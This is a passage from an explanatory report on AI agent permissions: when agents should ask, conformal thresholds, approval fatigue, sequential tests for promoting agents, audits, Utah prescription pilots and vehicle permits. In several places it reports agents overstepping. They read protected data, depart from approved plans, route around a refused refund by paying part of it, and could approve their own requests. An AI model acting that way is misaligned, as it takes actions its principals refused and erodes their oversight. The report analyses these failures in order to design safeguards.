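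Scope had the largest effect. The models chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user hadn't requested the action. Making an action irreversible lowered the rate by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points, though 13 of those 24 pairs also changed something else. Visibility made almost no difference.

The wording of the question also affected how often models chose to act. Pochampally put the same decisions to each model in five equivalent formats. Each model's largest change in that rate ranged from 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B.

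The most worrying result for a principal is that every model asked less often when it had to do the work itself. The table compares six of the models on the same 48 scenarios:

| Model | Chose to ask permission when judging | Stopped to ask when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 14.6% |
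| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways. When acting, the models had to work out the action themselves, and nothing in the task mentioned permission. Most real work is also like this, so an agent's answers about hypothetical cases are a poor guide to how often it will ask for permission.

People also disagree about when an agent should ask. The three students were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. Their agreement on whether the agent should act at all was 0.543, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it fell to 0.437 on which of the four responses was right. An instruction to "ask when appropriate" therefore doesn't set a standard an agent could reliably meet.

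Agents do much better when a written rule settles the question. Pochampally gave three of the models cases with an explicit policy and averaged each model's accuracy on cases where it should act and cases where it should ask. The averages ranged from 97.3% to 100%, and all six errors were unnecessary questions. The models also made no mistakes on 17 retail decisions with working tools.

This is good evidence for writing "ask before any refund above $50" instead of "use your judgment about large refunds", but the cases were short and mostly synthetic. In Redpanda's longer trials, agents with explicit rules still often read data that the rules protected. The shop should write the rule and have the guard apply it, so a large refund waits for staff whether or not the agent asks. The agent can still ask about other cases, and in AuthorizationBench the agents that consulted their users overstepped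 less often.

### What complaints can show

Users complain more about agents asking too little than too much. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used a language model to find 6,623 instances of an agent handling a task in a way its user didn't expect. The agent took a consequential action without asking in 276 of them (4.2%) and asked when it should have gone ahead in 81 (1.2%).

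These counts don't show that agents ask too little three times as often as they ask too much, because people choose what to post about and nobody counted the times when users were content with whether an agent asked. Mittal and colleagues also showed 73 experienced users descriptions of failures and asked which ones they had encountered. A failure's frequency in this survey had almost no correlation with its frequency on Reddit (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

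Both counts are probably too low. The survey's participants rated needless questions among the least serious failures, so many people may not bother to post about them. They rated not asking as more serious but hard to notice, so some users may never find out it happened. The shop would learn more by having staff review a random sample of its agent's conversations and count both kinds of mistake.

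### Setting a threshold from past cases

A fixed limit such as $50 does not reflect how doubtful a particular case is. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to set a cut-off for when the agent should ask, with a guarantee about the error rate. It needs calibration cases with known right answers, and a score for each case.

KnowNo, a system for robots, made the method well known in this setting. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls, one of them metal. A language model lists some possible actions and states its confidence in each. KnowNo then decides whether to ask:

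1. **Score the calibration cases.** The score is 1 minus the confidence that the model gave to the right action, so a high score means that the model did badly.
2. **Find the cut-off.** With *N* cases and an error allowance of *ε*, the cut-off is the score in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With 99 cases and an allowance of 10%, this is 100 × 0.9, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.
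3. **Discard unlikely actions.** In a new case, the robot keeps every action whose confidence is at least 1 minus the cut-off.
4. **Act or ask.** If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.7. The robot then keeps actions with a confidence of at least 0.3. If its confidence is 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, it keeps both options and asks. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.05, it keeps only the plastic bowl, so it acts without asking.

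The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new case resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right action remains an option. This holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, but such a model will ask more often. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

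Later systems apply the same idea to other kinds of agent. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) translates instructions into formal logic and consults a second model before asking a person. It keeps only the options that remain for both models, and asks a person if there is more than one. This reduces the number of questions, though a second model that makes the same mistakes would add little. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) discusses asking for help only when more than a set number of options remain. Raising that number means fewer questions, but accuracy falls towards what the model achieves without help.

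For agents that operate a phone, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, train a separate model to score the risk of each tap or keystroke before it happens. The agent may proceed if the score is at or below a threshold. CORA sets this as high as it can while keeping

(*h* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *n* is the number of calibration actions, *h* is the number of harmful ones that the threshold would let through, and *α* is the error allowance. With 99 actions and an allowance of 10%, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful ones. Another model then decides whether to abandon a blocked action, have the agent reconsider it or ask the user to confirm it, so not every blocked action becomes a question.

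The paper claims that an allowance of 1% limits harm to 1% of the actions the agent takes without asking. The formula guarantees less, because it counts harmful actions as a share of everything the agent proposes. If the agent carries out only half of its proposals without asking, up to 2% of those actions could be harmful. KnowNo's guarantee has the same limitation, since all its failures could be in the cases it doesn't ask about.

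The shop can apply the formula to its own trial, using its break-even error rates as the allowances. For large refunds, even with no errors in 60 cases, the formula gives 1/61, or 1.6%, above the 1% allowance. No threshold is strict enough, so all of these refunds go to staff. For small refunds, letting all 400 cases through gives 5/401, or 1.2%, well below the 7.5% allowance, so the agent doesn't need to ask.

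These decisions match the shop's earlier ones, but the formula requires only 99 large refunds without an error, whereas a 95% upper bound of 1% requires about 300. The formula needs less evidence because its guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples the shop might have drawn, and a lucky sample can produce a threshold that is too loose. Ren and colleagues correct for this by using 400 cases and a stricter cut-off that meets the target with 99% confidence. The shop should prefer such a correction because it will draw only one sample.

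A guarantee about whole actions can also hide errors in the part that matters most. Text from a stranger may influence the body of an email but should never determine the recipient. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) therefore sets a separate threshold and error allowance for each type of field, so that good results on many harmless fields can't offset failures in a rare, dangerous one.

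All of these guarantees hold only if new cases resemble the calibration cases, so they lapse if the shop rewrites its returns terms. Long jobs also break this condition, because each step affects the next. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole jobs, using the lowest confidence at any step. CORA can adjust for a change in the mix of cases by reweighting the old ones. If clearance goods made up 10% of the shop's calibration cases but 30% of its current ones, the old clearance cases would be weighted to count for 30% of the total. But reweighting can't account for a kind of fraud that appears in none of the old cases.

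### People who approve without reading

Asking protects the principal only if the person who answers is paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to keep clicking "approve" stop looking closely at what they approve.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in an experiment, 1,053 paid testers were each shown a clearly dangerous command in place of a real request partway through a session, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when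 it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Their catch rate may therefore be lower than ordinary users' would be. But its decline over a session fits earlier research, cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings.

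If the shop's staff caught only 13.6% of wrong large refunds, each $3 review would prevent about $2 of losses, even with the agent's error rate at its upper bound of 4.9%. The shop should test its reviewers by adding a few invented bad claims to their queue, with payment disabled, and counting how many they stop.

Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. The Decoder reports that new users run about 20% of sessions with full automatic approval, and that this share rises with experience. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them may be supervising the work instead of approving each step.

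User review fails partly because of the requests themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative, with a few involving both. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

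A long run of approvals is weak evidence that an agent is right. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

People also make mistakes when they have time to think. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an imaginary assistant could share. Every question included a warning that the assistant might collect data it didn't need, but 97% of participants let it share something unnecessary at least once. They let it share unneeded data 78% of the time when they believed the task required it, and 38% of the time when they recognised that it didn't.

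The participants did consider how sensitive the data was. They chose "always share" for 56% of requests about entertainment but only 22% of those about finance. Wu and colleagues used such patterns to build a model that predicted people's choices with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% when limited to high-confidence predictions. The model could spare users many questions, but it predicts what people would allow, not what they should allow, so it may reproduce their oversharing.

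### Better ways to ask

An agent can reduce approvers' fatigue by asking less often, but it must still ask the important questions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated approvers who grew more careless with each request. When the agent asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.31 per session, and actions that no longer needed approval accounted for 0.25 of that. An attack that split a payment into small pieces always worked when the policy had no limit on the total and never worked when it had one, which supports the shop's cap on each order.

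Software can also screen actions before they reach a person. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to block actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described screening by risk as still confined to academic research, but Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans that August. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, which is sensible given the 11% it missed.

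A good request describes what an action will do and whether anyone can undo it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also uses prompts that don't recommend approval. The shop's agent already has to state the amount and grounds for a refund. The shop should also show staff the customer's earlier refunds, and it should not highlight the "approve" button.

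Batching replaces many small questions with one larger one, such as whether to approve a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully, though plans may also need more correction. The agent may not follow the approved plan. Mittal and colleagues found 763 complaints about agents that departed from the expected course of work, so the guard still has to compare each step with what the person approved. Permission for a whole session is a riskier form of batching, because the person agrees before knowing what the agent will do.

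Approval for a consequential action should cover only that exact action. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a design in which an employee's confirmation names the agent, the account, the resource and the one permitted action. The confirmation expires if unused, and changing any detail requires a new one. If the connection fails and the agent retries, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. For higher-risk requests, the person confirms with something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey or a fingerprint, because the agent might otherwise approve its own request.

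The shop's policy falls short of this. It requires staff to approve the order and the amount, but doesn't say how many times the agent may use the approval, so the agent could pay the same $300 twice. The shop also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Treating silence as consent would turn a busy afternoon into a stream of unreviewed payments, and a fraudster could simply apply at night. It therefore adds a rule:

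```
ASK staff
  trigger:    the agent proposes a refund that it may not make alone
  show:       order, amount, delivery date, returns clause,
              and earlier refunds to this customer
  answer by:  a signed-in member of staff, never the agent
  covers:     one payment of that amount on that order
  expires:    24 hours after approval
  no answer:  no payment; after 4 hours, the agent tells the
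              customer that staff will decide
```

When refused, agents often look for another way to reach the same goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to do this, and that it can feel like overreach when the user objected to the action's aim, not just its method. If staff refused a $300 refund, the agent could still pay $50 of it within the cap on the order. To prevent that, the guard should record the refusal against the order and block any further refund on it until staff reopen the case.

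## Widening and narrowing permissions as evidence accumulates

When staff review a large refund, they also get evidence of how reliable the agent that proposed it is. If the agent keeps getting these refunds right, the reviews will cost more than they save, and the shop should let it issue large refunds without review. If its work later gets worse, the shop should require reviews again. Writing both rules in advance makes it harder to widen an agent's permissions because everyone is busy, or to narrow them because of one memorable mistake.

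### Promoting the agent

The break-even error rate for large refunds is 1%, so the shop needs good evidence that the agent's true rate is lower. If the agent makes no errors, 299 reviewed cases bring the 95% upper bound just below 1%. One error raises the number of cases needed to 473, and two raise it to 628. The agent already has 60 error-free cases from its trial, so it could qualify after another 239 without an error.

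Even a good agent can easily fail this test. An agent that errs on 0.2% of cases has a 55% chance of getting 299 right in a row. An agent that errs on 0.5% has a 22% chance, even though the shop would still save money by promoting it.

Staff already review every large refund, but those reviews are weaker evidence than the trial because the reviewer has seen the agent's answer and may simply agree with it. The staff who judged the trial had not seen the agent's answers. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the shop's reviewers noticed errors at the same rate, an agent that was wrong 7% of the time would appear to be wrong just under 1% of the time. The shop should therefore count only cases that staff have judged without seeing the agent's answer.

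### Why the count can't restart after an error

Suppose the agent makes a mistake on its 200th case. Fixing the apparent cause, setting the count back to zero and waiting for 299 clean cases in a row is less strict than it sounds, because any agent that sometimes gets things right will eventually pass.

An agent that errs on 1.5% of cases has a 1.1% chance of passing on any one attempt. Failed attempts are short, though, because an error soon ends them, and the average attempt lasts only about 66 cases. If *p* is the error rate, the average number of cases before a run of *n* correct ones is

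((1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1)/*p*

For *p* = 0.015 and *n* = 299, this is about 6,050 large refunds. A shop that made 400 a week would promote this agent after 15 weeks on average, even though its error rate had not changed.

Extending the sample after an error causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the shop looks at 299 cases, continues to 473 if it has found an error, and continues to 628 if it has found two. Each sample would be large enough if the shop had chosen it in advance. But an agent with an error rate of exactly 1% now has three opportunities to pass, so its chance of promotion rises from 5% to about 9%.

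### A test that allows for errors

Sequential tests let a principal check the results after every case without raising the risk of a wrong promotion. The statistician Abraham Wald developed them during the Second World War, when inspectors wanted to stop testing a batch of goods as soon as the answer was clear.

To run one, the shop picks an error rate that would make the agent well worth promoting, such as 0.2%, and compares it with the break-even rate of 1%. It keeps a score that starts at 1. After each case it multiplies the score by the probability of that result at 0.2%, divided by its probability at 1%:

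- A correct refund multiplies the score by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008.
- A wrong refund multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2.

The shop promotes the agent if the score reaches 20. For an agent whose true error rate is 1%, the score stays the same on average (0.99 × 1.008 + 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 1). A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The threshold therefore keeps the risk of promoting such an agent to at most 5%, however often the shop checks the score. Agents with higher error rates are even less likely to be promoted.

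| True error rate | Chance of 299 correct in a row, one attempt | Average cases to promotion if the count restarts | Chance that the score ever reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 55% | 410 | Certain, after about 620 cases on average |
| 1% | 5% | 1,920 | At most 5% |
| 1.5% | 1.1% | 6,050 | About 0.5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 21,000 | Less than 0.1% |

An agent that makes no errors now needs 373 cases instead of 299, but an error no longer ends the test, since about 200 correct refunds make up for it. The shop may count the 60 trial cases, provided it would also have counted them if some had been wrong.

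The shop also needs a rule for when to give up on an agent. If it stops the test when the score falls to 0.1, it will wrongly reject an agent with a 0.2% error rate at most 10% of the time. Two errors near the start are enough to end the test. The same agent shouldn't then get a fresh score of 1, because that would be another way of restarting the count. If the shop has really changed the agent, the new version can begin again, but the shop should record how many versions it has tried, because if it tests 20 bad ones, one may well pass.

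### Demoting the agent

Once the agent pays large refunds alone, the shop stops seeing its mistakes unless it looks for them. Suppose staff recheck 100 randomly chosen large refunds a week and raise an alarm if three or more are wrong. The chance of an alarm in any week depends on the true error rate:

| True error rate | Chance of an alarm in a week |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 2% | 32% |
| 3% | 58% |
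| 5% | 88% |

The shop would probably notice a jump to 5% within a week or two, but a rise to 2% would take about three weeks on average to cause an alarm. At a steady 1%, the shop would get about four false alarms a year. These figures assume that auditors catch every error. If they caught 80%, the chance of noticing a rise to 5% within a week would fall to 77%. The policy already uses the same limit for small refunds, but once a month, because those errors cost less.

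The alarm should go off at the third error, without waiting for the end of the week. Weekly totals can still miss a cluster of errors split between two weeks, but a running score avoids this. The score compares a 5% error rate with a 1% rate, so each error adds 39 points and each correct refund subtracts one, with a minimum score of zero. Three errors close together bring the score above 100, whatever day of the week they fall on.

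An alarm justifies suspending the agent's permission but not discarding its record. If every false alarm made the agent start over, an acceptable agent would spend much of the year requalifying. The shop can instead require staff approval for large refunds again and judge another 100. An agent with a steady 1% error rate would fail both samples less than 1% of the time. An agent whose error rate had risen to 5% would fail the second sample 88% of the time, and if it passed by luck, the weekly audits would probably catch it soon afterwards.

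Audits also make autonomy more expensive. If the shop rechecks a share *f* of the refunds the agent pays alone, each refund costs *fc* + *pL* on average, where *c* is the cost of a review, *p* the error rate and *L* the cost of an error. Approving every refund in advance costs *c*, if reviewers catch everything. Acting alone is therefore cheaper only when

*p* < (1 − *f*)*c*/*L*

With 400 large refunds a week and 100 audits, *f* is a quarter and the break-even rate falls from 1% to 0.75%. Repeating the sequential test against 0.75% takes 543 correct refunds in a row. If the shop made only 100 large refunds a week, it would have to audit all of them, so it might as well check them before paying.

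Large refunds need a cumulative cap as well. The shop accepts a loss of up to $4,000 from an undetected flaw, so if each error costs $300, the agent can issue 13 large refunds between staff checks. With 400 refunds a week, rechecking about a quarter of each batch provides the 100 audits.

### What voids the record

Changing the agent's model, instructions or tools invalidates its record, as it does any appraisal, even if the change should help. If the shop gave its agent access to photographs of damaged goods, the agent might make better decisions, but it might also accept doctored photographs as real, which it couldn't do before.

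The shop can rebuild much of the record in an afternoon by rerunning past cases. Reruns won't test how the agent handles a conversation, because a different agent would have asked customers different questions. The shop should therefore still require some live cases before restoring the permission.

When a new kind of case appears, the agent's record still counts for the kinds it has already handled. If the shop starts selling furniture, staff handle furniture refunds and the agent keeps its permission for everything else. A promotion can also change which cases arrive. Once customers learn that no human reviews a $400 claim, dishonest ones have more reason to make one, and a record built while staff were checking is weak evidence of how well the agent will handle those claims. Audits should therefore be more frequent in the first weeks after a promotion than later.

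A change in costs may change the decision even though the agent's record stays the same. If the shop halved the cost of a review to $1.50, the break-even rates would also halve, and an agent that had only just qualified for its permission would no longer qualify.

The shop adds these rules to its policy:

```
PROMOTE large refunds
  change:      staff approval to paying alone
  evidence:    score of 20 against an error rate of 0.75%
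  judged by:   two staff who have not seen the agent's answer
  decided by:  head of finance, who signs a new permission
  cap:         13 large refunds between staff checks
  expires:     after 3 months

DEMOTE large refunds
  sample:      100 large refunds a week, chosen at random
  alarm:       the third wrong refund in a week
  effect:      every large refund needs staff approval at once
  restored by: head of finance, if at most 2 of the next 100 are wrong

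VOID record
  trigger:     new model, new instructions or new tools
  effect:      every large refund needs staff approval,
               and the score returns to 1
  partly void: for a new kind of goods or new returns terms,
               only those refunds go back to staff
```

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing a promotion scheme of this kind on medical prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to suspend enforcement of particular state rules so that a company can try an AI system under supervision. The first such agreement on prescriptions covers Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The system may renew them for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

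The signed text, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals directly and physicians review all of them afterwards.
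3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Under the agreement, physician review covers 250 patients in total. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum, gives the same count and puts the number of approved drugs at 192. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each class of drug, but the agreement contains no such rule.

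If 250 independent cases contained no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2%. But the list runs from vitamin C to apixaban, a blood thinner, and a wrong renewal matters far more for apixaban. If patients were spread evenly across the roughly nine drug classes, each class would have about 28 cases, and 28 cases without an error give an upper bound of 10%. A patient who renews several drugs adds more decisions, but those decisions aren't independent.

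The agreement also sets no passing figure for any of the first phase's benchmarks, which include how often the system approves a renewal and how often physicians agree with it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says the system must show "consistent safety" before it moves to the next phase. Without a number, the state can use its judgment in cases nobody foresaw, but it will find it harder to refuse a company that has waited a long time.

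Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewer wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case. The figure rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician accepted it.

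The 97% agreement rate overstates competence. A second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had objected, so the extra review could raise the rate but never lower it. Nobody checked the other 91% for mistakes. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent review. But a request for more information is less serious than a harmful prescription, so the 9% isn't an error rate in the shop's sense either.

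The system passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, and the physicians thought it had been overly cautious in 31% of these. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That may well be sensible, but the physicians checked the system as it was before any such change, and the extra approvals would come from cases it used to pass to a physician.

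The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* includes a status report from about three months into the pilot, which mentions no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians from none to "minor-to-moderate." An outside team hired to attack the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users.

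In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They objected that nobody had consulted the board and that every refill calls for a fresh clinical decision. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal, which is a good answer only for the first phase. The board and the office have since set up a joint working group.

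The permission is formally easy to withdraw, since either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. It also lapses automatically at the end of its term, which was 12 months from October 2025, with one possible extension of up to a year.

The pilot has moved slowly. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that a physician still had to approve every renewal in October 2026. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state has kept the programme but dropped two drugs from the list. In this way, a principal can narrow a permission by removing the riskiest tasks without changing the level of autonomy.

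### What Utah changed in its later pilots

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more health pilots, including a second refill service, run by August AI. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) lists what the office changed for that service after its experience with Doctronic. Outside evaluators will vet the programme, and a formula will sort drugs by risk to decide which are suitable. The formula addresses the weakness of counting vitamins and blood thinners together, at least in deciding which drugs to include.

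Another of the pilots lets an app from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients. A physician reviews prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400. From then on, physicians check at least 10% a month. This agreement does set pass marks for moving to the next stage. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), physicians must agree with at least 95% of the app's prescriptions, and the app must miss no "hard stops", meaning cases where a patient shouldn't get the drug at all. The state must also approve each step.

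These pass marks are clearer than Doctronic's but still loose for so few patients. The app would pass if physicians disagreed with five of 100 prescriptions, although the upper bound on its disagreement rate would be about 10%. How strict the rule on hard stops is depends on how many unsuitable patients turn up, even though it sounds absolute. If the app caught all of ten such patients, it could still be missing up to 26% of them in general.

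This is probably acceptable for acne creams. The pilot covers eight medicines that patients apply to the skin, and Nolla's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The same standards would be far too weak for blood thinners. Nolla also met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

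### Permits for automated vehicles

Regulators of automated vehicles have had to specify in more detail where a permission applies. A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions its maker designed it to drive in, such as the area, type of road, speed, weather and time of day. Like the conditions of an appraisal, it limits where the permission applies, because evidence from dry city streets doesn't show how well the vehicle drives on a motorway in fog.

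California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means use by the public. The permits resemble the levels of autonomy, but each also has its own domain. In September 2021, for example, the department allowed Cruise to run a commercial service on surface streets in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour. A company has to apply again to add areas or raise the maximum speed.

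Under the rules California adopted in 2018, most of the evidence came from the manufacturer, which had to test the vehicle in conditions like those it was meant to operate in, describe the results, and certify that it considered the vehicle safe. The rules set no maximum error rate. Companies also had to report collisions within ten days. The state's Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether a company may carry paying passengers.

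Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In June 2025 the government said it would pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and put the whole scheme into effect in the second half of 2027, so the pilots are due to start before the full standard applies to any vehicle.

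Deaths are too rare to establish that standard by counting them alone. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its vehicles do no worse than this average, and it might have to start again after each substantial change to the software. Regulators therefore have to rely on more common events, such as minor collisions and hard braking, along with simulations and their own judgment of the manufacturer's case.

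The Cruise case also shows how a regulator can withdraw permission in steps. In August 2023, after several incidents that included a collision with a fire engine, the Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its driverless fleet, and Cruise agreed. On 2 October another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing but let it keep its permit to test with a safety driver.

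The department gave two reasons, that the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Officials said they had learned about the dragging from another agency, while Cruise said it had shown them the full video. A scheme that depends on a company's own reports can't work if the regulator doubts them, so a lack of candour can justify withdrawing permission even when the error rate is acceptable. The British act therefore makes it an offence to withhold safety information or give false information when applying for authorisation.

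| Scheme | Evidence required | Who judges it | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, Doctronic | Reviews of 250 patients, then 1,000, with no stated pass mark | The company's physicians judge cases; the state decides on phases | Either side may end it at any time; it also expires |
| Utah, Nolla | 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | Physicians, overseen by one the licensing board chose; the state approves each step | It expires after a year unless renewed |
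| California vehicles | The maker's test results and certification for a stated domain | The motor vehicle department | The department can suspend one permit and leave another |
| British vehicles | A case that the vehicle is as safe as a careful and competent driver | The government | The government can vary, suspend or withdraw authorisation |

None of these schemes promotes a system automatically when it reaches a certain score, and the shop shouldn't either. But the shop can measure its own errors cheaply and without asking the agent's supplier, whereas these regulators depend on the companies for much of what they know.

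### Authority creep

Promotion rules help only if people use them. Otherwise, limits can loosen step by step through authority creep, which Joshi and colleagues consider one of the main ways that agents go wrong in financial firms. They quote a description of the result in which no one had actually decided to loosen the limits.

At the shop, someone might raise the $50 limit on small refunds by 20% every quarter, because prices have gone up or staff are busy. The limit would reach $60, then $72, then about $104 after a year and about $446 after three years. By then the agent would be paying, on its own, nearly all of what used to be large refunds. No single increase would have looked important enough to need new evidence. The appraisal would still show an upper bound of 2.3%, but that bound would come from a trial in which no small refund was above $50.

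Comparing each new limit with the previous one hides this, so the head of finance should compare it with the limit the shop tested. Any increase above the tested limit, however small, is a promotion and needs test cases of the new size.

Oversight can also shrink without a formal decision. Utah's agreement sets physician review at 5–10% of Doctronic's renewals in the last phase, so the company could halve the share reviewed without amending the agreement. Doctronic also hopes to add injectable drugs to its list once the system has proved safe. Adding them with the state's open approval wouldn't be authority creep, but a good record with tablets would still be weak evidence about injections.

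Creep is hard to trace afterwards because responsibility is divided. Joshi and colleagues describe firms in which one team owns the model, another the infrastructure and a third the policy, so nobody can work out who authorised a disputed action. AgenticRei logs which version of the policy applied to a decision, but not who changed the rules or why. The shop should therefore keep a separate list of every change to a limit, recording who approved it and on what evidence; an entry that lists no evidence may be the earliest sign of creep.

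## Letting software adjust the agent's autonomy

Every increase in the refund agent's authority so far has needed a person's signature, but conditions can change faster than people can respond. A faulty batch of lamps could bring in a thousand claims overnight while the head of finance is asleep. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's authority can become inappropriate even when the agent hasn't changed, and that some agents now revise their own instructions, skills and memory as they work. An appraisal of such an agent could be out of date within a day.

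Researchers have built software that adjusts an agent's autonomy automatically. It reacts quickly and can set separate permissions for each door or file, which few people would have the patience to do. However, it often learns from poor evidence, so it is safest when it can only narrow an agent's authority or restore authority that a person has already granted.

### Kaa and the broken beeper

*Kaa* (2005), by Bradshaw, Jung and colleagues, introduced a part of KAoS that makes such changes while agents are running. Kaa, short for KAoS adjustable autonomy, can alter an agent's permissions, obligations, abilities or circumstances. It estimates the expected utility of each change by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. It makes a change only if that looks better than making none.

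In one example from Kaa's designers, a robot must sound a warning before it moves, but its beeper has failed. Unless something changes, the robot has to stay where it is or break the rule. The table uses invented figures to show how Kaa might compare some options, and a lower cost is better.

| Option | What it changes | Cost of delay and effort | Chance of an injury | Expected cost if an injury counts as 2,000 | Expected cost if an injury counts as 200 |
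|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | Nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Repair the beeper | Abilities | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Clear people out of the way | Circumstances | 4 | 0.1% | 6 | 4.2 |
| Suspend the duty to beep | Obligations | 0 | 1% | 20 | 2 |

If an injury counts as 2,000, clearing the area is the best option and suspending the duty is the worst. If it counts as 200, suspending the duty is best. Someone has to supply that number, and a careless guess could lead Kaa to drop a rule that protects people. The shop's break-even rule also depends on estimates, but the shop can test its agent and look up what wrong refunds have cost. Few principals will have comparable records of what happened when robots moved without beeping.

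Policy limits what Kaa itself may change. Jung and colleagues explain that the KAoS vocabulary treats operations on policies as actions, so people can govern those operations with ordinary rules. For example, a rule could forbid Kaa to suspend any duty that protects people. This would rule out the last option in the table without anyone having to agree on how heavily to weigh an injury.

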